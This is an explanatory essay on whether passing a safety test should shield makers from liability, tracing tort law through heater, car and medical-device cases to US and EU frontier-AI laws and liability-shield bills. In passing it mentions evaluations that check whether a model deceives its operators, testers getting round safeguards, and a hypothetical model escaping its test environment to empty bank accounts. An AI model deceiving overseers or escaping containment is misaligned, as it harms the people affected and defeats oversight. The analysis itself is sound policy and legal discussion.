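# Passed safety tests as shields against liability and blame, from cars and medical devices to AI models

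## What passing a safety test can do in law and in judgements of blame

Many products must pass a safety test before anyone may sell them, and makers have others tested voluntarily because buyers and insurers expect it. Carmakers crash cars into barriers and measure their exhaust, and laboratories overheat toasters. In the past few years, the companies that build the most capable AI models have begun testing them for dangerous abilities before release. The tests exist to keep dangerous products off the market, but if a product passes and still hurts somebody, the maker can also cite the result as a reason why it should not have to pay damages, face an investigation or take the blame. Lawyers have argued for decades about how much that reason should count. For AI the argument is newer, and legislators are still drafting many of the rules.

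### Liability, negligence and defect

A tort is a wrongful act or omission that causes a harm courts will recognise, and tort liability is the resulting duty to compensate the injured person. The US Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists the purposes of tort law as compensation, deterrence and, sometimes, punishment. Most US tort law is state law, and judges developed much of it case by case.

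Negligence is the tort of carelessness. The person suing (the plaintiff) has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it fell short of that duty, that she was injured, and that the shortfall caused the injury. A passed test bears mainly on whether the company fell short, because putting a product through a respected test is some evidence that the company behaved as a careful company would. The result has no bearing on whether the plaintiff was injured and little bearing on what caused the injury.

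Under strict liability, a company has to pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Product cases are the standard example. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* sets out the general American rule, under which the plaintiff has to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but doesn't have to prove anything about the company's conduct. One reason courts give for this rule is that a business can absorb or insure against the loss more easily than an injured customer can.

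The case then depends on whether the product was "defective", which can mean that the individual unit was badly made, that the whole design is too dangerous, or that the warnings are inadequate. A passed test on one unit is weak evidence about whether a different unit was badly made. Passed tests matter most in disputes about design, which have made up the great majority of American product liability cases since the early 1980s. To decide whether a design is too dangerous, a court usually has to ask how much danger is reasonable, which brings back some of the reasoning about care that strict liability was supposed to exclude. Product liability has traditionally covered physical goods, so a court might not treat an AI model as a product at all.

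### How much a pass can count for

Suppose a portable electric heater has passed the required safety test, which tips it over on a hard floor and checks that the power cuts out. In a tenant's flat, the heater falls onto a thick rug, which bunches up and holds the cut-out switch in. The heater starts a fire that leaves the tenant with $200,000 in medical bills and lost wages. She sues the maker, claiming a design defect. The outcome depends on how much weight the law gives the passed test. There are roughly five possibilities, listed here from weakest to strongest.

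| Weight of the pass | What the tenant must prove | What the maker must prove | Who bears the $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A defect, and that it caused her burns | Nothing; the jury never hears about the test | The maker, if she proves her case |
| Evidence for the jury | The same | Nothing, but it may show the jury the result | The maker, if the jury finds a defect despite the pass; otherwise the tenant |
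| Rebuttable presumption | The same, with enough evidence to overcome a starting conclusion that the heater was safe | That the heater passed | The maker, if she overcomes the presumption; otherwise the tenant |
| Complete defence | That the pass was invalid; proof of a defect no longer helps her | That the heater passed and met any other conditions | The tenant, unless she defeats the pass itself |
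| Immunity or preemption | That her claim falls outside the bar | That the bar covers her claim | The tenant, unless the legislature has set up a fund |

Telling the jury that the heater passed a safety test doesn't change the tenant's burden of proof, but it does change what the lawyers argue. The maker's lawyer shows the certificate, and the tenant's lawyer replies that the maker knew people put heaters on rugs. American courts mostly treat compliance with a safety standard this way.

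The tenant had to prove the defect even without a rebuttable presumption, so the presumption's effect depends on how much contrary evidence the rule demands. If any credible evidence is enough, the presumption falls away once her engineer has testified. If she has to show that the test itself was inadequate, she may need to commission a study of heaters falling on rugs. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the expert work costs $50,000 either way, and that the presumption cuts her chance of winning from 60% to 30%. Before legal fees, her suit is worth $70,000 without the presumption (0.6 × $200,000 − $50,000) and $10,000 with it (0.3 × $200,000 − $50,000). Few lawyers would take the case for $10,000, so the presumption can end it just as a complete defence would, even though she could overcome the presumption in theory.

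If passing a safety test gives a heater's maker a complete defence, a tenant who sues the maker loses even if everyone agrees that the heater was defective. The parties therefore argue about whether the heaters sold matched the one tested, and whether the maker told the laboratory everything it knew. The tenant may also sue someone the defence does not cover, such as her landlord.

Immunity and preemption take effect earlier. A judge can dismiss the suit at the start, before the maker has to hand over its internal emails, so the tenant may never learn whether the maker's engineers knew about the rugs. An immunity is a bar that a legislature creates for certain defendants or claims. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law, which can eliminate the tenant's claim because tort law is mostly state law. Congress can displace all of state law or only part of it, so a great deal depends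 on the wording. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a 2026 discussion draft in Congress that would suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The draft exempts laws of general applicability, so it would probably suspend state rules on testing models but still allow an ordinary negligence suit.

### Compensation, regulators' attention and blame

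A pass may also change how closely regulators look at a company and whom people blame, and both can change independently of whether the company owes damages. Under strict liability, the heater maker may owe the tenant $200,000 even though nobody thinks it did anything wrong. If instead its engineers had watched heaters set fire to rugs and kept quiet, but a statute gave the company immunity, it would owe her nothing and most people would still blame it. The safety agency has a few dozen inspectors for thousands of products, so it will tend to focus on those without certificates and may come back to this heater only after several fires.

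A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. The heater maker gets a de facto safe harbour from the busy agency, which is protection that no law grants but that a pass gives in practice, because regulators, courts or the public stop asking questions. Such protection is hard to measure because no statute sets it out and nobody records the investigations that an agency never opened. Volkswagen had this protection for years, while its diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests with the help of software that weakened the emissions controls on the road.

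When a tested product injures someone, several parties may share the responsibility. The heater's maker chose the switch. The laboratory ran the test, and may have run it badly. A regulator wrote a test that used a hard floor. The landlord, a professional user like a hospital or a firm building on an AI model, bought the heater and put it in the flat. The tenant stood it on the rug, and she bears the loss if nobody else pays. Their legal exposure differs a good deal. For instance, according to the Congressional Research Service's primer, people can sue the US government over its employees' torts only on the terms that Congress has set. Developers of AI models can point to the same range of parties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state's law on frontier models, expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that "another person, entity,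 or factor" may be responsible for a catastrophe.

### What an AI evaluation is

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before release. The tester picks a danger, such as that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and writes tasks that stand in for it because nobody can safely test the real thing. The model attempts the tasks, sometimes with its usual refusals removed so that the tester can see what it can do. In other tests, the safeguards stay on and the tester tries to get round them, or checks whether the model deceives its operators. The developer compares the results with a threshold and decides whether to release the model, add protections or wait.

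Developers' own staff do most of this work. Some developers also invite outside evaluators, and some give government institutes early access. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI as having agreed to testing before release by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. After Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, the White House briefly considered a government review before release, but the executive order issued in June 2026 made early access voluntary. CSIS also cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism.

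### What the law required by late 2026

Three US states had passed laws on frontier models, which the laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The other two states' laws follow the pattern of California's, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and comply with it. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*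 (2026).

New York's RAISE Act copies most of this but shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois went further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. Legislators in California and New York had considered compulsory outside checks but dropped them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In early December 2026, therefore, only California's duties were in force.

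Complying with any of the three acts does not protect a developer from lawsuits. Each act adds to the developer's duties under other law and leaves existing remedies in place. The Illinois act does reduce double regulation, because a developer that meets a federal standard designated by the state counts as complying with the act to that extent. The risk assessments cover only "catastrophic risk", which all three states define as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. They don't cover a chatbot that gives one patient dangerous medical advice, which is perhaps the closest AI equivalent to the heater fire.

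The EU AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. As CSIS summarises it, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of the largest models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A serious incident can be the death of one person. These additional duties start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European AI Office can also apply them to smaller models it names. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that three models were above the American threshold and about fifteen more were between the two thresholds.

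The Act lets a provider do the evaluation itself. Providers that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already accepted as safe or they cannot find suitable experts. Companies objected that this requirement went beyond the Act, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who led the code's work on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

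Neither the American nor the European rules set an agreed pass mark for AI models. In the heater test, the power either cuts out or stays on. For an AI model, the state laws have the developer define its own thresholds, which it may change later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A model that crosses a threshold may still go on sale with extra safeguards, if the developer's framework allows it. The EU's four duties are too broadly worded to supply a number. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes even the Illinois audits as confirming that companies kept to their own standards. When a developer says its model "passed", it may mean that the model stayed below the company's own threshold, or that the model crossed it and the company judged its safeguards good enough.

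That makes it awkward to give a passed AI test the stronger kinds of legal weight. A judge who has to presume that the heater was safe can look up the test, but for an AI model the judge would first have to find out what the developer measured and who chose the threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that a senator introduced in February 2026, avoids this difficulty by basing protection on publication instead. It would shield a developer that publishes a safety protocol and a transparency report, unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

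## The case for protecting developers who pass

Without legal protection, a jury decides after an accident whether the product was safe enough, in a case about one injured person. Supporters of protection would rather have professional risk assessors decide before the product goes on sale. They also argue that companies will test more, and record more of what they find, if nobody can use the results against them.

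### Juries, hindsight and uncertainty

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, applies the argument to AI. Ball, who wrote the paper as a fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, warns that if legislators leave the matter to tort law, "judges and juries with no particular expertise" will write the first real standards for AI developers. Courts can rule only on the cases people bring, so the questions they answered would depend on chance. Most suits end in a settlement or a dismissal, so few produce a ruling that other developers could learn from. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whichever company has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that ran partly on Anthropic's models. If a business had used Manus and harmed somebody, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however little it had to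 do with the harm.

Most of the experimental evidence against juries comes from W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University. For *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, he gave almost 500 jury-eligible people a series of accident cases. They misapplied the rules of negligence, and they did worst when the chance of an accident was small and the possible loss was very large, as would be true of an AI catastrophe. State judges made fewer mistakes about risk. Viscusi didn't test expert agencies, though, so his results support taking such cases away from juries more strongly than they support taking them away from courts.

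Hindsight is part of the trouble, because an accident looks more likely once it has happened. Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie described a hypothetical railway to two groups and told only one of them that an accident had occurred. People who knew about the accident were much more willing to blame the company, and judges showed the same bias to a lesser degree. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Richard Lempert disputed that this research justified changing how courts set punitive damages. A dated test result should help a jury resist hindsight, since it records what the company knew at the time. But a developer doesn't need immunity to get that benefit, because it can show the jury the result.

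Developers also want to know in advance how much care is enough. Negligence law holds a company liable only for harms it could reasonably have foreseen, but Ball doubts that this limit means much for a product that can do most of what human intelligence does, since almost any harm is then foreseeable. Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone, whose suppliers don't pay when a customer uses the service to commit fraud. In the 1980s, makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to buy insurance because nobody could predict what courts would award. Ball fears that "one bad ruling" could set back American AI development by far more than a month.

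Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. By the estimates Ball cites, victims receive about half of what defendants pay, compared with 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. That is a good argument for replacing lawsuits with a fund, but none of the AI proposals described below would set one up.

Finally, protection can encourage testing that no law requires. An outside audit takes money and staff time, and it may turn up something embarrassing. A developer that gets nothing in return has little reason to volunteer. Ball's framework and the bills in Congress and Illinois would all give developers some immunity from lawsuits in exchange for accepting audits or publishing information.

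### When a company's own analysis becomes evidence against it

When a company looks for a danger, finds it and sells the product anyway, its own findings become the plaintiff's best evidence. In a 1973 memo, General Motors engineer Edward Ivey valued each death in a fuel fire at $200,000 and calculated that preventing all such fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. Plaintiffs later argued that GM could have moved the fuel tank to a safer place for $8.59. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury that had heard about the memo awarded six burn victims $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, points out that GM's analysis was flawed even as a cost-benefit calculation. Economists at the time of the trial valued a life at about $7 million, which clearly justified the cost of moving the tank.

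Chrysler faced a similar case over a minivan door latch. It had calculated that a stronger part would cost $100,000 in tooling plus 50 cents per vehicle. After a six-year-old was thrown from the van and killed, a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. The trial judge in the GM case cut the punitive award to about $1.1 billion, and an appeals court overturned the one against Chrysler.

In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), Viscusi tested whether doing a risk analysis itself provokes juries to punish a company. A sample of 489 people eligible for jury service read about a car with a dangerous electrical system. A safer design would have cost the maker $40 million, or $400 per car, and prevented ten expected deaths, at $4 million per life. They also read that the courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 and that the company had since fixed the design. Each person read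 only one version of what the company had done beforehand, received standard legal instructions, and decided whether to add punitive damages. Viscusi later ran a follow-up with 206 more people.

| What the company had done before the accident | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought any risk was insignificant | 85% | $1 million |
| Weighed cost against lives, at $800,000 per life | About the same | $3.5 million |
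| Weighed cost against lives, at the $3 million the federal road safety agency used | No lower | $10 million |
| Follow-up: a staff engineer did an analysis that played no part in the decision | 89% | $3 million |
| Follow-up: did an analysis, and explained that similar ones had led to safer doors and other improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The company that copied the government's method faced a median penalty ten times that of the company that had done no analysis. Viscusi suspects that the $3 million figure anchored jurors, who had to name a larger number if they wanted to make the company care more about safety. A careful explanation lowered the penalty, but only to what the company would have faced without the analysis.

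Viscusi thinks that carmakers learned from this to stop studying safety risks. In 2014 GM recalled millions of cars over an ignition switch linked to at least 13 deaths, and its 315-page internal report mentions no safety study of the switch. Managers had told staff to avoid the word "defect". Viscusi's explanation is plausible, but he infers it mainly from the absence of documents, and a company can neglect safety for other reasons.

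The experiment has the usual weaknesses of mock-jury work, since people read a short summary and answered a survey without hearing lawyers argue over the evidence. Robert MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a published comment on the study, found the result unsurprising after the scandal over the Ford Pinto, in which Ford had decided against an $11 safety change. The bigger problem is that we can learn little from the study about how jurors would treat a developer that passed a safety test, because none of the imaginary companies had passed one. Each had sold a car without a safer design that would have saved ten lives. The closest AI equivalent is a developer whose evaluation finds a dangerous ability and which releases the model anyway because it thinks the remaining risk is worth taking.

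Viscusi's remedy is also much narrower than immunity. If a company followed federal methods and found that a safety feature cost more than it was worth, the company could show the jury its analysis, but the plaintiff could not. If the analysis favoured the feature and the company left it out, the company would get no protection. Viscusi would consider a full defence to negligence claims later, perhaps with the US Department of Transportation reviewing and approving each analysis.

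California already requires large AI developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, so they can no longer avoid testing altogether for fear of creating evidence. That fear could still affect how hard they look for problems and what their staff put in writing.

### Where American law already protects a pass

The US Supreme Court has given strong protection to companies in at least three kinds of case, and its reasons differ a good deal.

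*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) arose after a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery when a doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per device. A 1976 statute prevents states from setting safety requirements for medical devices that differ from the federal ones. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that a jury's verdict against the maker would amount to such a requirement. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the FDA had weighed this device's benefits and risks and that Medtronic could not change the design without the agency's permission. He wrote that a jury, by contrast, "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design", because the patients the device has helped are not in court.

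Riegel's family could still have sued the maker for breaking FDA rules, since such a claim would add nothing to what federal law already required. The protection also depends on how thorough the review was. Most devices reach the market by a quicker route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA spent about 20 hours on each of these reviews, and in 1996 the Court had allowed an ordinary design claim over a device cleared this way to go ahead.

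*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) shows that meeting a government standard may not be enough to protect a manufacturer from liability. Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no airbag, and she argued that leaving out the airbag was negligent. Honda had complied with the federal standard, but under the statute, compliance did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Supreme Court still ruled for Honda, by five votes to four. Justice Stephen Breyer found that the Department of Transportation had deliberately chosen a mixture of airbags, automatic belts and other devices, phased in over several years, partly because it feared a public backlash against any single one. A state-law duty to fit airbags in every car would have defeated that plan. Eleven years later, the Court allowed a suit against Mazda over a lap-only seat belt that the same standard permitted,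 because preserving that option was not an important goal for the department.

The third case, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), concerned David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot who survived a crash off the Virginia coast but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards against the water pressure, and a jury awarded $725,000. No statute protected the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court created a defence, again by five votes to four, and sent the case back for the appeals court to apply it. Scalia reasoned that choosing military equipment means trading safety against combat performance, and that the government is free to make that choice without facing a lawsuit. He added that if its suppliers had to pay instead, they would raise their prices or refuse the work.

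To use the *Boyle* defence, a contractor must show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment met them, and that the contractor warned the government of any danger it knew about and the government did not. Scalia included the duty to warn because a contractor would otherwise have a reason to withhold information about risks.

In each of these cases, a federal body had made a definite choice about what the plaintiff complained of, or about a range of options that included it. No American agency makes such a choice about AI models. The federal government tests some before release but doesn't approve their designs, so the AI proposals have to base protection on something else.

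### Ball's framework

Ball would protect developers certified by private bodies. A government commission would license several of these bodies, each with its own technical standards, and a developer could pick one and submit to a yearly audit. In return, the developer would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. California's SB 813 proposed a similar trade in 2025.

If a criminal used a certified developer's model to empty people's bank accounts, for example, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. They could still sue the developer if the model escaped from the company's test environment and emptied the accounts by itself. Ball would also allow claims under statutes, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws. A developer that behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence loses the shield.

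Developers would have an incentive to choose the most lenient body. To counter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would immediately end protection for every developer that body had certified. That should make careful companies avoid lax certifiers. But a developer could also lose its immunity because of a competitor's accident, which reduces the certainty the scheme is supposed to provide.

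Ball is open to weaker versions of the immunity. It could cover only harms below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, the developer might get only a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care, or no protection. Another version would replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption covering every tort claim, though Ball expects that some developers would then not bother to join.

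### The RISE Act

Cynthia Lummis, who represents Wyoming in the U.S. Senate, sponsored the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. The bill covers AI that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use in serving clients. A developer would be immune from civil liability for the product's errors in that setting if it published certain documents before release. These include a model card, which describes the training data, evaluation methods and results, and the model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape the model's behaviour. The developer would also have to tell professionals about known limitations and failures.

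Lummis described the aim as "predictable standards that encourage safer AI development while preserving professional autonomy" (quoted in VentureBeat, 2025). Professionals would remain liable under ordinary malpractice rules. The reasoning is that a doctor who knows what a tool can and can't do is well placed to catch its mistakes.

Suppose a model overlooks a dangerous drug interaction and a doctor follows its advice. If a competent doctor would have noticed the interaction, the patient can sue the doctor. Otherwise, the doctor wasn't negligent, the developer is immune, and the patient bears the loss. The Act defines an error to include false output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, so the immunity covers a good deal of ordinary carelessness, but not recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

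The Act sets no minimum score, so a developer could report poor results and keep its immunity if it reported them properly. It would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If it missed that deadline, it would lose protection only for later harm caused by the missing update. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group that advised Lummis's office, tentatively endorsed the bill but thought 30 days might be too long in a crisis. Kokotajlo also worried that companies would black out too much as trade secrets, or would accept liability and publish nothing. The bill was supposed to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Congress had not passed it by then.

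### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois bill SB 3444 would have shielded developers who publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, but only for disasters it called "critical harms." The text published by the Illinois General Assembly defined these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, through either the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model that involved no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it.

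This reverses Ball's idea of withdrawing protection as the harm grows. If a model's unsupervised actions seriously injured 99 people, all of them could sue for negligence, but if 100 were seriously injured, none could unless the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. Supporters might answer that jurors are worst at judging the largest losses and insurers find them hardest to price, but those losses would also leave the most victims without compensation.

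Besides publishing the two documents, a developer had to follow its protocol before release. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and thresholds, but the developer chose the thresholds, and the bill set no result that would disqualify a model. The developer could skip the publication requirements for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially, in capabilities or in the risk of critical harm, from one it had already evaluated.

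Developers had an easier way to qualify. A developer would count as having complied if it had "produced" a protocol substantially similar to the one in the bill, even an unpublished one, and signed an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement had to give the agency access to the developer's models, facilitate evaluations of them, and let the government release information about evaluations of models already on the market. The model didn't have to pass an evaluation, and the agency didn't have to finish one before release. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements in the EU's code of practice.

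In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter for OpenAI, Chris Lehane (2025) had asked California's governor to count compliance with federal and international frameworks as compliance with state law. The Illinois bill attached this idea to a liability shield. It also accepted compliance with another state's substantially similar framework as compliance with its own terms. Since California's law was already in force, the biggest developers could arguably have gained the shield by doing paperwork already required of them. That undercuts the claim that they needed protection to draw them into testing.

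OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice as saying that such approaches reduce "the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems" while letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, objected to a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. The bill, including its liability shield, would have lapsed once the federal government set overlapping requirements.

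In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (2026) quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers "near total protection from liability" in exchange for meeting a weak publication requirement. Another law professor, Anat Lior, pointed out that companies engaged in very dangerous activities usually have to pay for harm whether or not they were at fault, while this bill would make victims prove intent or recklessness. Anthropic also opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

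By mid-May, OpenAI had changed its position. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces the quote from a report in the newsletter Transformer. She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards harmonised national standards, and that some people had taken its silence on the safe harbour as an endorsement. Supporting the bill is hard to separate from supporting the safe harbour, because the protocol and the report were conditions for getting it. Without the safe harbour, the bill would have required almost nothing of developers.

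The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the committee deadline was extended three times before the bill returned to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026. Illinois bills usually stay there after missing their deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 instead, which requires yearly audits and has no liability shield. Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026) reports that SB 315 passed with broad support.

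## The case for treating a pass as evidence only

SB 315 makes Illinois developers hire auditors but doesn't specify how much weight a clean audit carries in a lawsuit. The ordinary American rule therefore applies, and juries consider a pass only as evidence. Supporters think this rule suits AI at least as well as cars and drugs, since AI standards are newer and developers mostly write their own.

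### The rule and its reasons

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) summarises American case law, and courts often follow it. Under section 4(b), compliance with a safety statute or regulation counts in the maker's favour when a court decides whether a design or warning was defective, but the court can still find a defect in a product that passed a required test. Section 4(a) is stricter with makers who break the rules. If a heater fails a required tip-over test, for example, the law treats it as defective with respect to tipping over.

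Treating a pass only as evidence makes sense if safety standards are minimums. A regulator writing one test for every heater on the market usually picks a level that most of the industry can reach. A heater that fails is almost certainly too dangerous, but one that passes may still be unsafe on a rug.

As an exception, the Restatement's official commentary says a judge may treat compliance as decisive if the standard is recent, addresses the exact issue in the case, and came from a thorough, expert process. Supporters of stronger protection could fairly call this a concession of their main point, since it accepts that a good enough test can deserve more weight. The disagreement is then about whether a legislature should grant that weight in advance or a judge should decide after examining the test.

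Section 4(b) covers only statutes and regulations. If a maker passes a voluntary test, the pass shows at most that the maker did what careful companies in its industry do, and American courts have long held that this may not be enough. The best-known case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Weather stations had broadcast warnings, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. Few tug owners supplied receivers, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment. Federal law required some ships to carry radio transmitters for calling for help, but Hand thought this had no bearing on whether a tug needed a receiver to hear the forecast.

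Custom would be an even worse measure of care for AI developers, because there are so few of them. In the 2025 index that CSIS cites, four of the seven firms did not report substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. If custom set the standard of care, a developer that skipped those tests could have argued that this was normal.

### The Ford Pinto

In May 1972, Lily Gray's Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at somewhere between 28 and 37 miles per hour. The Pinto's fuel tank ruptured and the car caught fire. Gray died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns.

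The Pinto broke no federal rule on rear-end collisions because the standard on fuel leaks covered only frontal crashes, into a barrier at 30 miles per hour. Regulators proposed a rear-impact test in 1969, but none took effect until the 1977 model year.

Ford ran its own tests while developing the Pinto, partly to see whether the car would meet the proposed rule, and they showed that it would not. When a moving barrier hit prototypes from behind at 21 miles per hour, the impact drove the tank forward and punctured it. In another test at that speed, a production Pinto's filler neck tore out of the tank and a bolt head pierced the metal. Several modified cars passed, including one with a rubber bladder inside the tank and another with a stiffer rear structure. According to evidence at the trial, improvements costing $15.30 per car would have kept the tank safe in a crash like Gray's.

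In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, and Gray's family about $560,000. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million as a condition of denying Ford a new trial. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), the California Court of Appeal upheld the result and said Ford had shown "callous indifference to public safety."

If compliance with federal standards had been a complete defence, Grimshaw would have recovered nothing from Ford. But the case is weaker evidence against a narrower defence that protects makers only from claims about dangers a test covers. Ford had passed no required rear-impact test, so that defence would not have blocked Grimshaw's claim. The case does clearly show how long a standard can lag behind a company's own knowledge. Ford knew about the problem with the tank before the car went on sale,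 and the federal test arrived more than five years later.

*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, showed that the popular version of the story is wrong in several ways. Federal investigators counted 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires, while a 1977 article in *Mother Jones* magazine had estimated that Pinto fires had killed 500 to 900 people. The article also publicised a Ford memo that weighed the cost of a safety change, $11 per car, against the value of the lives it would save. The memo was about fuel leaks in rollovers, and its figures covered all American cars and light trucks. Ford wrote it after designing the Pinto, and the Grimshaw jury never saw it.

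In the accident figures Schwartz examined, Pintos made up 1.9% of the cars on American roads in 1975 and 1976 and 1.9% of the cars in fatal accidents involving fire. Their overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars, and lower than some. The Pinto did somewhat worse than its rivals in deadly fires after rear-end collisions, the subject of the lawsuit. Schwartz's corrections therefore weaken the car's reputation as a firetrap more than they weaken the claim about its design.

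The memo's real purpose also supports the evidence-only rule. Ford prepared it to persuade federal regulators not to adopt a stricter fuel-leak standard. Companies are entitled to make such arguments, and regulators need the information. But if compliance were a full defence, a company that had successfully argued for a weaker standard could then use it to defeat claims by the people it injured.

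### When federal approval leaves lawsuits alone

The Supreme Court shielded Medtronic from a suit over its catheter in *Riegel* and Honda from a suit over a missing airbag in *Geier* because a jury verdict would have overridden a federal body's deliberate choice. Three other decisions show that even extensive federal involvement can fall short of such a choice.

Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after the wire connecting her Medtronic pacemaker to her heart failed. The FDA had cleared the wire by its quicker route, as substantially equivalent to older ones, and had told Medtronic not to treat the clearance as an endorsement of its safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), all nine justices agreed that Lohr could sue over the design. The agency had checked for "equivalence, not safety", so a verdict against Medtronic would not contradict anything the agency had decided.

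In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), Thanh Williamson had died in a head-on collision while wearing a lap belt in the middle row of a Mazda minivan. Her husband and daughter had lap-and-shoulder belts and survived. Federal rules let carmakers choose either type for Williamson's seat. The Department of Transportation had not required shoulder belts there mainly because it doubted they were worth the cost. Justice Stephen Breyer, who had written *Geier*, explained that regulators make such cost judgements all the time, and that if each one blocked lawsuits, almost every federal minimum standard would become a maximum. The Court ruled for the family without dissent.

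*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) is probably the closest of the three to AI. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, went to a clinic with a migraine, and a clinician injected her with the anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The drug got into an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of this danger but did not forbid the injection method the clinician used. Wyeth, the manufacturer, knew of at least 20 earlier amputations. A jury found the warning inadequate and awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the trial judge reduced to reflect a settlement with the clinic.

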